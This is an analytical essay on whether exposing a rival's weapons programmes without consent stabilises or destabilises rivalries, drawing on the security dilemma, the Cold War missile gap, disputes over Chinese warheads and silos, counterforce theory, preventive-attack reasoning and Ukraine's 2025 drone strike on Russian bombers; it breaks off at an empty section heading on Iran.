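# Whether exposing a rival's weapons and AI programmes without its consent stabilises or destabilises the rivalry

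## What unilateral exposure is and why rivals assume the worst

Unilateral exposure means revealing a state's weapons or AI programme without that state's consent. Rival governments, independent analysts and leakers all do it. Defenders think it stabilises a rivalry by replacing guesses with facts. Critics think it gives an enemy targets, starts arms build-ups or pushes programmes further into hiding.

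The decision to expose a weapons programme can fall to a single analyst. The Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2022), which draws on interviews with 20 analysts and 8 journalists, describes one who had followed Iran's nuclear programme for some time and saw on satellite images what looked like a large, undeclared expansion. The analyst trusted the reading but worried about adding to international tension, and so asked official contacts, who clearly wanted a delay. The analyst guessed that they were negotiating to get inspectors into the site, but published anyway. Inspectors did get in, but the account doesn't show whether publishing helped. Public pressure may have opened the site, or the officials might have opened it sooner had the analyst waited. The story is anonymous, and the Center altered some of the report's accounts to protect the people in them.

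### Who exposes, and what consent changes

Governments sometimes expose a rival deliberately and sometimes almost casually. In August 2019 a commercial satellite photographed smoke over Iran's Imam Khomeini Space Center after an accident there. The next day President Donald Trump tweeted a sharper picture of the site. It may have come from classified US sources, according to *The Gray Spectrum*, the Stanley Center's report on a workshop about the ethics of publishing such images.

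Independent analysts work from outside. In July 2020 Iran's Atomic Energy Organization released a photograph of what it described as an incident at an "industrial shed" under construction. Six days later the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, published overhead images that showed something very different. The Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart compared the two versions for an advisory board of the US energy department in *Understanding Nuclear Threats* (2023).

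Leakers are insiders who disclose what the state trusted them to keep secret. They may know what a building is for, which a photograph of its roof seldom shows, but outsiders have trouble checking their claims. Claims by opposition groups about secret sites are also hard to check. In 2015 the National Council of Resistance of Iran claimed that a company in Tehran had a nuclear facility in its basement. Within a week, a team led by Jeffrey Lewis of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies showed that the evidence was false. The council's photograph of a lead door, for instance, came from a commercial Iranian website, as Zegart writes in *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* (Defense One).

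Unilateral exposure differs from a state's own disclosures and from inspections it has accepted, because someone else decides what is revealed. A state that discloses chooses which fact to give up, and a state that accepts inspectors negotiates what they may see. In 2010, for example, the United States declassified the size of its nuclear stockpile, 5,113 warheads, which gave an enemy no locations to target. An analyst with satellite images starts with a place and the outline of a building, and has to infer the contents. Analysts also estimate totals, however. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Matt Korda (2026) recounts that his Federation of American Scientists colleagues Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris had just estimated the same stockpile at 5,100 warheads.

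### From spy satellites to private analysts

For much of the Cold War, only governments could afford to photograph other countries from space. The American Corona satellite returned its film in a capsule that aircrews had to catch in mid-air over the Pacific, and its first 13 missions failed. The fourteenth, in 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined, according to Defense One. The Soviet Union launched its own photographic satellite in 1962.

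Journalists came next, when ABC News aired civilian satellite images of the Chernobyl disaster within a week of the accident in 1986. By 1987 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had listed ways that private use of such images could cause trouble. A badly misread image could start a crisis, but even correctly read images could reveal military operations under way, provoke a foreign government into retaliation, make a crisis harder to manage, or give intelligence to third parties.

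This work is usually called open-source analysis, which means drawing conclusions about hidden activity from material anyone can obtain, such as commercial satellite images, permits and company records. Christina Krawec's *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (2025) describes a common way to save money, in which the analyst scans free, coarse images for signs of construction and, on finding a change, buys a sharp image of that place. Korda writes that affordable sharp images in 2010 resolved about one metre, enough to spot an aircraft on a runway but not to identify its type. Several companies now offer 25 centimetres or better, and radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud. Private researchers used such tools to find 320 new missile silos in China in 2021, and others now track the construction of AI data centres.

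Wider access has also brought more errors, and those that exaggerate a threat leave a rival more frightened than if it had known nothing. Amateurs have mistaken a livestock pen for a nuclear test site and the foundation of a hotel for the start of a nuclear plant. In 2011 a Georgetown University professor and a group of students suggested that China was hiding thousands more warheads in tunnels than US intelligence believed. They were wrong, but their study led to congressional hearings and made officials recheck estimates that were already accurate.

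### The security dilemma

A state can fear its rival even when neither side wants a war. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, so the rival arms in turn. Most later work builds on the account that the political scientist Robert Jervis gave in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Germany knew that a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended.

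Governments make this worse by misreading each other. A government that considers its own arms obviously defensive will assume that its rival does too. If the rival then objects or builds up its own arms, the government takes this as proof of bad intent. Jervis cites US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told the Senate in 1949 that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty.

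Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he splits into two questions. One is whether it costs more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar the other side spends on attacking forces, which matters mostly for arms races. The other is whether, with the forces both sides have now, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow, which matters mostly in crises.

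The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour's territory, so a state that relies on them poses little threat. Mobile heavy artillery is especially good at breaking fortifications, so buying it gives some warning of an attack. But many weapons serve both attack and defence. Egypt's 1973 offensive against Israel, for example, depended on anti-aircraft missiles, which look plainly defensive. Jervis combines the two variables into four cases.

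| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A milder dilemma: both sides can be reasonably safe at once |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

Information matters in all four, but its effect varies, and Jervis's historical examples point in opposite directions. He argues that if the governments of 1914 had understood how strongly trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, none would have had a reason to rush its armies forward. But the 1950s, when both superpowers relied on vulnerable bombers and missiles, would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable those forces were, because they would have felt more pressure to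 strike first. Both examples are counterfactuals and concern knowledge of military technology in general rather than of one rival's hidden sites, but they are enough to refute the idea that knowing more is always calming.

### How uncertainty becomes a worst-case assumption

A worst-case assumption means planning as if a rival has the most dangerous capability that the evidence does not rule out. US planners adopted it openly. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said, "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case." Five years earlier he had advised President Kennedy to double the estimated requirement for strategic forces, according to a transcript that Michael Krepon quotes in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

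Suppose two states both reason this way. Each wants 50 missiles to survive a surprise attack, and destroying one on the ground takes two attacking missiles on average. With 100 missiles each, both are content, because an attack by all 100 would destroy 50 and leave 50.

Now suppose state A sees a large new building in state B. It is a warehouse, but A can't rule out that it holds 40 more missiles. An attack with 140 missiles would destroy 70 of A's, so A builds up to 120 to have 50 left. B sees the build-up, also allows for 40 hidden missiles, and goes to 130. A responds by going to 135. The increases shrink until each state has 140. Together they have bought 80 missiles because each feared hidden weapons that didn't exist.

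Let *R* be the number of missiles that must survive, *k* the average number that one attacking missile destroys, *b* the rival's visible missiles and *u* the most it might be hiding. A state then needs *R* + *k*(*b* + *u*) missiles. If both states follow this rule and *k* is below 1, each ends up with (*R* + *ku*)/(1 − *k*). If each might be hiding 40 missiles, that uncertainty adds 40 missiles to each arsenal when *k* is 0.5 and 160 when *k* is 0.8. When *k* is 1 or more, no number of missiles is enough, and the side that fires first can disarm an equal opponent. *k* therefore represents Jervis's first variable. His second matters if B can see that A's new missiles are of a type that cannot hit missiles on the ground, because B then has no reason to build more in response.

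Exposure can change both *u* and *k*. A photograph showing that the building holds only crates lowers *u* and removes A's reason for the extra missiles. A photograph showing where B hides its mobile missiles makes B's force easier to destroy, which raises *k* for anyone attacking B. If a photograph shows that the building does hold 40 missiles, A's build-up to 120 was correct and A has no reason to undo it.

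Real governments are less mechanical than this, though McNamara did see something like it in Soviet behaviour. He wrote in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the Soviets seemed to view American forces as a potential first-strike threat, as Americans viewed theirs, and he read their new protected silos as a response. But Harold Brown, who was Secretary of Defense a decade later, remarked that the Soviets built up whether or not the United States did. To the extent that Brown was right, ambition or bureaucratic habit drove part of the Soviet programme, and better information about American forces would not have slowed that part.

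### Three tests of stability

"Stabilise" has several meanings, and arguments about exposure often go wrong because the two sides use it differently. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, James Acton (2013) complains that governments regularly use "strategic stability" with no clear meaning. Three separate tests are more useful than the single term.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the theory in 1960. If each side's missiles can destroy the other's, each has a reason to strike first because it fears the other will. The best protection is a survivable force, meaning weapons that an enemy cannot destroy in a first strike because they are hidden, mobile, hardened or numerous. An exposure supports crisis stability if it makes a first strike less attractive to both sides.

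Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build more weapons because of what the other has. Acton traces arms-race instability to the same fear of losing weapons in an attack, but over a longer timescale. A state that doubts its weapons would survive may fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more over years. Early in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned, correctly, that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. Acton writes that this was part of the reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba.

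The remaining test is whether exposure makes a preventive attack less likely, meaning an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Acton's definition leaves this out because it covers only fear of an enemy's first strike in a crisis, and a preventive attacker may face no crisis. Jervis notes that Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death, but Bismarck also said that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

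An exposure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, warns that openness may set off a build-up or raise the chance of nuclear use, and these need not happen together. Suppose a state keeps 60 missiles on trucks and its rival fears it has 200. Publishing the true number weakens the rival's case for building more. Publishing where the trucks park gives the rival a better chance of destroying them in a crisis and their owner a reason to fire early.

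The Iranian site is a different case because Iran had no nuclear weapons to lose, so crisis stability in Schelling's sense hardly applied. Exposing the site could reduce the danger of a preventive attack by getting inspectors inside, or increase it by showing Iran's enemies that the programme was growing and that an attack would be harder later.

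## The case that exposure calms rivals

People who think exposure calms a rivalry argue first that secrecy is harmful. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made this argument before anyone had tested a nuclear weapon. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, learned in England about the American-British project to build an atomic bomb, and began urging both governments to prevent a secret arms race.

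### Bohr's open world

Bohr put the idea to President Roosevelt in a memorandum of July 1944 and in a long conversation that August. He thought the American lead would not last, because scientists kept finding easier ways to make the material for a bomb. He thought states would have to open their industries and military preparations to one another to prevent an arms race prepared in secret. He expected no state to agree to this without a guarantee of its own security in return. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he called for universal access to scientific discoveries and international control of every major technical enterprise. He thought this was practicable because the distinctive industrial effort needed to make bomb material would make control easier.

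By 1948 the wartime alliance had broken down, and Bohr told the US State Department that closed borders were distorting each side's view of the other's situation and motives. He proposed that the United States immediately offer mutual openness. He argued that even a refusal would be useful, because the government that refused would seem to lack confidence in its own cause. Bohr (1950) published his memoranda in *Open Letter to the United Nations* and appealed for an "open world" in which every country would know about the others' social conditions, industry and military preparations.

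Bohr wanted states to open themselves by agreement, which is very different from unilateral exposure. He warned that an offer made late, when rival preparations were well advanced, would look like coercion, which no great nation would accept. Defenders of exposure can therefore use his account of what secrecy does, but they need a further argument for acting without consent. They usually argue that states rarely consent. For example, the UN negotiations on atomic energy had failed by the time Bohr published his letter.

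### Why rivals cannot simply ask

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave a more exact account of how secrecy leads to war. He began by asking why governments fight at all, since war harms both sides and two governments that knew how a war would end could agree on roughly that outcome instead. In his example, two states bargain over $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

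If each state is sure it would win, war looks worth $80 to both, and no division of $100 can give each of them that much. More generally, if one state puts its chance of winning at *p* and the other puts its own at *r*, together they will demand at least 100(*p* + *r*) − 40 dollars. A deal is possible only if *p* + *r* is no more than 1.4. The true chances add to 1, so facts that bring both estimates closer to the truth leave more room for a deal.

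Ignorance alone can't explain war, however, because both sides would gain by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that each also has reasons to mislead. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. If state A makes smaller demands when state B sounds more willing to fight, B will sound as willing as it can, whatever its real intentions, and A will learn nothing from what B says. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

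Telling a rival the truth about one's military strength can also be dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, and it might have got a settlement without fighting if it had persuaded the Russians of its strength. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

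A state can make its word more credible by doing something that a bluffer would find too risky or expensive, such as mobilising troops, but that may bring on the war it hoped to avoid. Evidence gathered without the state's consent avoids this risk. The state did not choose what the satellite photographed, so its motive to lie matters less. If a government insists that a missile base is years from completion, its rival has little reason to believe the claim but might believe a photograph of bare foundations.

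Such evidence can still mislead. A state that knows it is being watched can build decoys, so pictures are most convincing when they show things that are expensive to fake. The government releasing the pictures may also want to make its rival look threatening. Independent analysts can help if they publish their images and reasoning for others to check. The survey experiments in *Private Eyes in the Sky* found that commercial satellite images could strengthen or weaken the effect of government claims on public opinion, depending on what the images showed. According to Korda, diplomats have told analysts that independent estimates of nuclear arsenals let them talk more productively with foreign counterparts without giving away secrets.

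### The missile gap

The best-known case of facts replacing fear is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviets had announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In February 1959 Khrushchev claimed that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the episode by Bird and Bird. The first Soviet ICBM was in fact so unwieldy that the Soviets deployed it at only one operational location. Yet during the 1960 election campaign, in which John Kennedy made the gap an issue, the American press credited the Soviets with hundreds of launchers, according to a US intelligence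 veteran's memoir, *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*.

U-2 spy planes couldn't settle whether the Soviets had a large missile force. They photographed the main Soviet missile test ranges but missed most of the areas where the Soviets might have deployed missiles. President Eisenhower also suspended the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, and in 1960 the Soviets shot one down. Analysts therefore had to prove that there was no large missile force anywhere in a vast country. In the spring of 1960 an intelligence working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the known test range. Air Force intelligence replied that the other agencies were missing the evidence.

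That August the agencies admitted that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site, but they still forecast hundreds of launchers. The estimate, which survives as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, gives three projections for mid-1963: 200 launchers from the Army and Navy, 400 from the CIA director and 700 from the Air Force. With so little direct evidence, the analysts reasoned partly from what they thought Soviet planners would want. The Air Force's intelligence chief believed that the Soviets wanted enough superiority to dictate terms to the United States or destroy it as a world power. The Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were overestimating the threat by dismissing the lack of evidence, which he considered evidence in itself. Budgets also influenced the estimates, since each service's share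 of defence spending depended on which Soviet weapons seemed most threatening.

The next table compares the forecasts the agencies adopted in February 1960 with the numbers analysts later established. Both sets of figures come from Bird and Bird's volume.

| Soviet ICBM launchers at mid-year | Actual | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
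| 1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| 1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Corona satellites, which began returning film in August 1960, could photograph the areas the planes had missed. As coverage improved during 1961, one suspected site after another turned out to be something else or barely begun. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that spring that Khrushchev was bluffing. According to a memorandum that the State Department later published, by early September estimates for mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, and the CIA had come to think its own figure of 50 to 100 was probably too high.

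Later that month the agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. Their new estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, which turned out to be right. Only the Air Force disagreed, holding to about 50 launchers for 1961 and 250 for 1963. For medium-range missiles, though, the photographs supported the agencies' earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

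The correction came during the Berlin crisis. A year earlier, most of the agencies had expected that by the end of 1961 the Soviets would be able to severely damage most US bomber bases in their first salvo. Leaders who believed that would have felt pressure to use their bombers before they lost them. The agencies now judged the Soviet ICBM force to be only a limited threat to American nuclear forces, which eased that pressure and supported crisis stability, at least on the American side.

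### What the correction did not change

The missile gap is weaker evidence for exposure than it first appears. The September estimate was top secret, so successful spying, rather than public exposure, reassured American officials. Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric made the new assessment public in a speech in October. The knowledge also went only one way. Americans learned that the Soviet Union was weaker than they had feared, which did little to reassure Soviet leaders.

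The correction did not stop the American build-up either. After Sputnik the United States had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and by 1967 it had 1,054 land-based ICBMs. McNamara said in his speech that year that he had been insuring against what the Soviets might build later, and that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. If he was right, satellites supplied only part of the information he needed, because they could show the launchers that existed in 1961 but not those the Soviets would decide to build in 1965. By October 1972 the Soviets had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a US assessment posted by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents.

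Defenders of exposure can reply that the arms race would have been worse without satellite photographs, because American planners would have gone on preparing for 350 to 640 Soviet launchers in 1963 instead of about 100. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, credits reconnaissance satellites with ending the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence and steadying the competition. This is plausible, but it can't be tested because it depends on how the 1960s would have gone without satellites.

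### Satellites and wars since 1950

Comparing many pairs of countries is a better test than studying a single rivalry. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) examined whether pairs of states were less likely to have military disputes with high casualties between 1950 and 2010 when one or both had reconnaissance satellites. Such disputes were statistically significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke explained that the result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. The paper's abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, which could be small despite being statistically significant.

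Early and Gartzke attribute the effect to the loss of surprise. Most spying stops working once the target discovers it, but a satellite keeps taking pictures even when everyone knows it is there. An attacker that knows the other side can see its troops gathering may decide against attacking, and the defender has less reason to strike first out of fear of a surprise attack. Satellites also help attackers find targets, but Early and Gartzke argue that because both sides know this, the weaker one usually makes concessions instead of fighting.

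The study has limits as evidence about unilateral exposure. The first countries with spy satellites were also nuclear powers, and nuclear weapons deter attacks too, so the satellites' effect is hard to isolate. The main finding also concerns government satellites, and governments can keep their pictures secret. Good commercial images were widely available for only about the last decade of the data. A limited test suggested that they also reduce the risk of attack, the researchers wrote in Good Authority, a political science website. The proposed mechanism applies to armies massing for an invasion. It gives little reason to think that photographs of a slowly growing weapons programme would slow an arms race or avert a preventive attack.

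### The warheads in the tunnels

Independent analysts can also calm a rivalry by showing that an alarming claim is false. The best example concerns a 2011 claim from Georgetown about hidden Chinese warheads. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist, and his students suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when other estimates ranged from 80 to 400. Their sources included Google Earth, blogs, military journals, a fictionalised Chinese television show and a 400-page manual from China's missile force, according to DefenceTalk's summary of a *Washington Post* report. Much of their argument rested on the size of China's tunnel network. Karber asked why China would need some 3,000 miles of tunnels for about 300 warheads.

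One reply was that a small force needs hiding places most. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) pointed out that China feared an American attack and might well dig on that scale to protect a few hundred weapons. It also noted that in the late 1970s many Americans had similarly feared that Soviet missiles could destroy theirs on the ground, and that the MX missile was one response. Under one plan for the MX, the Air Force would have moved 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters. Anyone who assumed that every shelter held a missile would have overestimated the force by a factor of 23.

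Other critics disputed the figure of 3,000 Chinese nuclear weapons. Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist, traced it from Chinese blog posts to a message on Usenet, an early internet discussion system, and from there to a dissident publication in Hong Kong. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2011) called that publication an unreliable source for the size of China's arsenal. Kristensen concluded in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* that the figure was about ten times too high.

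Karber's critics made these rebuttals without a new picture of the tunnels. They could retrace his reasoning because he had used material that they could find too, whereas in the missile-gap years outsiders could not check the Air Force's secret list of suspected launch sites. But open-source analysis had also produced the false alarm, and the rebuttals mainly helped the public and Congress return to an estimate that officials already held.

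### When the facts are worse than the fear

In both the missile gap and the tunnel dispute, the truth was less alarming than the claim. But in 2021 researchers found 320 Chinese silos. According to Korda, Russia had less than half that many in operation, and the United States had only about 130 more. US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the find, which was more alarming because the evidence was credible.

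Defenders have a partial answer. A government that really assumes the worst has already planned for the largest force the evidence allows. In the earlier missile formula, finding some of the hidden missiles only moves them from *u*, the possible hidden force, to *b*, the visible one, so the number the government needs stays the same. New facts can lower that number but can't raise it.

But people often work from a best guess rather than assuming the worst. Outside analysts had long credited China with a couple of hundred nuclear weapons, so the discovery of its new missile silos led them to raise their expectations. Exposure is therefore most likely to calm a rivalry when secrecy has led to exaggeration, as with Khrushchev's missiles, and least likely when secrecy has hidden a real build-up.

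Counting a rival's weapons also reveals little about what it wants. When the US agencies cut their estimate in September 1961, they still believed Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs. Defenders of exposure can fairly say that capability limits what a hostile government can do. Khrushchev, for example, could not have disarmed the United States with 25 launchers that autumn, whatever he wanted.

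This is less comforting when the rival already has the forces it needs. In January 2022 Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that satellites had deprived Russia of surprise as it massed troops around Ukraine, and that this might make President Vladimir Putin hesitate. They added that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why. Russia invaded the next month. They later argued in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, and that American and British warnings had forced Russian commanders to adjust their plans. Early and Gartzke also recalled that many observers had suspected Putin of bluffing, misjudging what he would do even though they knew about the build-up.

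Even a government that knows its rival's weapons and intentions may decide to attack. Fearon's explanation of preventive war assumes that both sides know everything relevant. Suppose, adapting his example, that A and B will divide the $100 next year, and that B's chance of winning a war will fall from 70 per cent now to 30 per cent by then. Fighting now is worth $50 to B. Next year A will need to offer only $10, because a war will then be worth no more than that to B. A would promise B $60 to prevent a war now, since that would leave A with $40 instead of the $10 it can expect from fighting. But B can't make A keep the promise once A is stronger, so B attacks now. If B learned from published images that A was about to grow stronger, publishing them gave B its reason to attack.

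## The case that exposure gives an enemy targets

Published images can show an attacker where and when to strike. The danger is greatest for weapons that deter only while they stay hidden. Missiles on trucks, for example, deter attack because an enemy has to expect that some will survive and be used to retaliate. Revealing all their locations can remove that protection even if neither side has become more hostile.

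### From a location to a usable target

An attacker needs more than a weapon's location to destroy it. The attacker has to find the weapon, identify it, track it if it moves, and time the strike to arrive while the weapon is still there. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance of success at each of these four steps has only a 41 per cent chance of completing them all. If a published photograph makes finding the weapon certain and changes nothing else, the chance rises to 51 per cent. If the attacker cannot track the weapon at all, the photograph makes no difference.

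Exposure can also help with the later steps. Early in 2026 a Chinese company, MizarVision, published satellite images of American bases in which software had labelled the equipment. According to Army Recognition's trade-press article *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases*, such labelling let Iranian forces identify equipment in minutes rather than hours.

Publishing a weapon's location does the least harm when the weapon is a fixed missile silo. Silos take a long time to build in full view of satellites, so a rival that has satellites has probably found them already. Their protection comes from thick concrete and from the number of other silos an attacker must also hit. Exposure does more harm when a state hides which silos are loaded. Under the American MX plan, a map of all the shelters would have helped an attacker little, but a list of the few occupied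 ones would have let it ignore the rest.

Construction plans may also reveal more about a silo than its location does. In May 2025 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* and the Danish outlet Danwatch reported on 2 million documents from a public Russian procurement website. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, writes that military contractors were still sending sensitive files through the site in September 2024, including blueprints for missile silos and bunkers. Blueprints can help an enemy judge how strong an attack a silo would withstand, which is hard to tell from satellite images.

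Exposure endangers a mobile missile more, because concealment is its main protection, but the danger depends heavily on how old the information is. Suppose the truck carrying the missile can drive at 40 kilometres an hour. Half an hour after a satellite photographs it, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After two hours the area is about 20,000 square kilometres, although roads and terrain narrow the search. A picture of a truck in the field is soon out of date, but a picture of its garage can stay useful for years, because trucks return there for maintenance and many may be inside when a surprise attack comes.

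Submarines are hard to find except in port. Ports are large and rarely secret, so an enemy gains little from learning their locations. A recent picture of the docks is more useful, since it shows how many boats an attack there could destroy. A reliable way to track submarines under water would be far more damaging, because it could expose the whole fleet at once, but photographs from space do not provide one.

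### Lieber and Press on the end of hiding

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that every nuclear power is finding it harder to hide its weapons. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. For much of the nuclear age, a disarming attack was nearly impossible because states could harden or conceal their weapons. Lieber and Press argue that more accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, and that better remote sensing has done the same to concealment. According to a King's College London summary, they also think this helps explain why nuclear powers have kept competing, since they would have had less reason to if their arsenals were certain to survive.

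One reply is that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, attributes this view to optimists about nuclear stability. Arithmetic partly supports it. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 60 missiles, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, its chance of destroying all 60 is only about 5 per cent. On average three missiles would survive, which could destroy three cities.

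But the attacker's odds of destroying every missile rise quickly as its chance against each one nears 100 per cent. At 99 per cent, it has a 55 per cent chance of destroying all 60, so a little more information can matter a great deal to an attacker that is already very good. The optimists' reply is also strongest in peacetime, when the attacker can choose between three missiles landing on it and none. A government convinced that war is coming anyway will compare three missiles with 60, and may decide to strike.

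A government that fears only three of its exposed missiles would survive an attack may let field commanders fire them without further orders, which makes an accidental or mistaken launch more likely.

Lieber and Press's argument also gives only limited support to the case against publication, because it concerns what the most advanced militaries can now find for themselves. If the United States can already locate a rival's mobile missiles, an outside analyst who publishes a picture of one tells the Pentagon little. Their argument is therefore a stronger reason to fear secret surveillance by a rival government than to fear publication by a think tank.

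### Why an unfinished programme can invite attack

A weapon still under construction cannot be used to retaliate, so attacking the programme may be much less dangerous now than later. A government considering a preventive attack must estimate the chance *w* that the programme will produce a weapon, the chance *s* that a strike would stop it, the harm *H* that the weapon would do to the government's interests, and the losses *C* it would suffer by striking. If it cares only about these, it will attack when *w* × *s* × *H* is greater than *C*.

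Suppose *H* is 100 and *C* is 20. A government that suspects a programme but can't find most of it might put *w* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.3. The expected benefit of a strike is then 15, which is less than *C*, so the government holds back. Photographs of a nearly complete plant might raise *w* to 0.8 and *s* to 0.6, which makes the benefit 48, more than *C*. Once the rival has a weapon it can use in reply, *C* may rise above 100, in which case no strike is worthwhile. Exposure is most dangerous when the programme is advanced enough to alarm the rival's enemies but hasn't yet produced a weapon that would deter them.

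The same photographs could also prevent an attack. If they showed an abandoned site and cut *w* to 0.2, the benefit of attacking would fall to 12, even with a 60 per cent chance of hitting the right place. So this is an argument against exposing programmes that are real and advancing, but it supports exposing false alarms.

Israel has bombed several reactors before they began operating, including Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Iraq had bought Osirak openly from France. Syria built its reactor in secret, Israel found it through its own intelligence, and the public learned what the building was only after the attack. Both cases fit the logic of preventive attack, but neither supports the further claim that publication by outsiders sets off such attacks, because Israel didn't need outsiders to locate the reactors.

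### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Two recent wars provide more direct evidence about targeting. In both, the relevant attacks came after fighting had begun, so these cases can show whether exposure makes attacks more effective, but not whether it makes war more likely.

On 1 June 2025, after 18 months of preparation, Ukraine's security service launched drones from vehicles inside Russia at bombers parked in the open on several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Liang puts the likely loss at 12, including seven of an estimated 52 Tu-95MS strategic bombers in service.

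Some commentators blamed a treaty for leaving Russia's bombers exposed to Ukraine's drone attack. Michael Flynn, a former US national security adviser, wrote that the bombers "HAVE to be out in full view due to nuclear treaty obligations", as Asianet Newsable reported. bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia's nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (2025) made the same claim about New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons. If they were right, openness that Russia had accepted to reassure the United States would have helped Ukraine destroy Russian bombers.

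The claim is almost certainly wrong. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, said the treaty did not stop Russia from putting its bombers in hangars. It required a state to display a bomber in the open only when declaring that aircraft eliminated, according to Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* (2025). Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, agrees that hangars were legal as long as they did not hinder the counting of aircraft. Russia had in any case suspended its participation in 2023.

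Starchak blames Russian decisions instead. Planners assumed that fear of a nuclear reply would deter anyone from attacking part of the nuclear force. Officers worried that hangars would slow take-offs and tie the bombers to the few airfields that had them. Military leaders had discussed shelters since 2022, but procurement was slow and Russia had built none.

Published information doesn't seem to have mattered much either. Podvig thought a person on a hill with binoculars could have confirmed that the bombers were there. Russia couldn't easily hide them by moving them, since only four of its airfields were suitable as permanent bases. It had spread the bombers out after earlier Ukrainian attacks, and Ukraine hit them at their new bases. The drone operators reportedly chose their targets directly, which solved the problem of timing. The difficult part was getting the drones close enough, which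 satellite pictures could not have done.

The attack also did little damage to nuclear deterrence. Podvig said Russia's ability to retaliate rests on its land-based and submarine missiles, and bombers play at most a supporting role. Russia could therefore lose some bombers without fearing that it was being disarmed. A country whose only nuclear weapons were on aircraft might have reacted very differently. But Starchak warned that similar operations could target submarines in dock and missile systems whose positions enemies also know.

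### Iran's strikes on American bases

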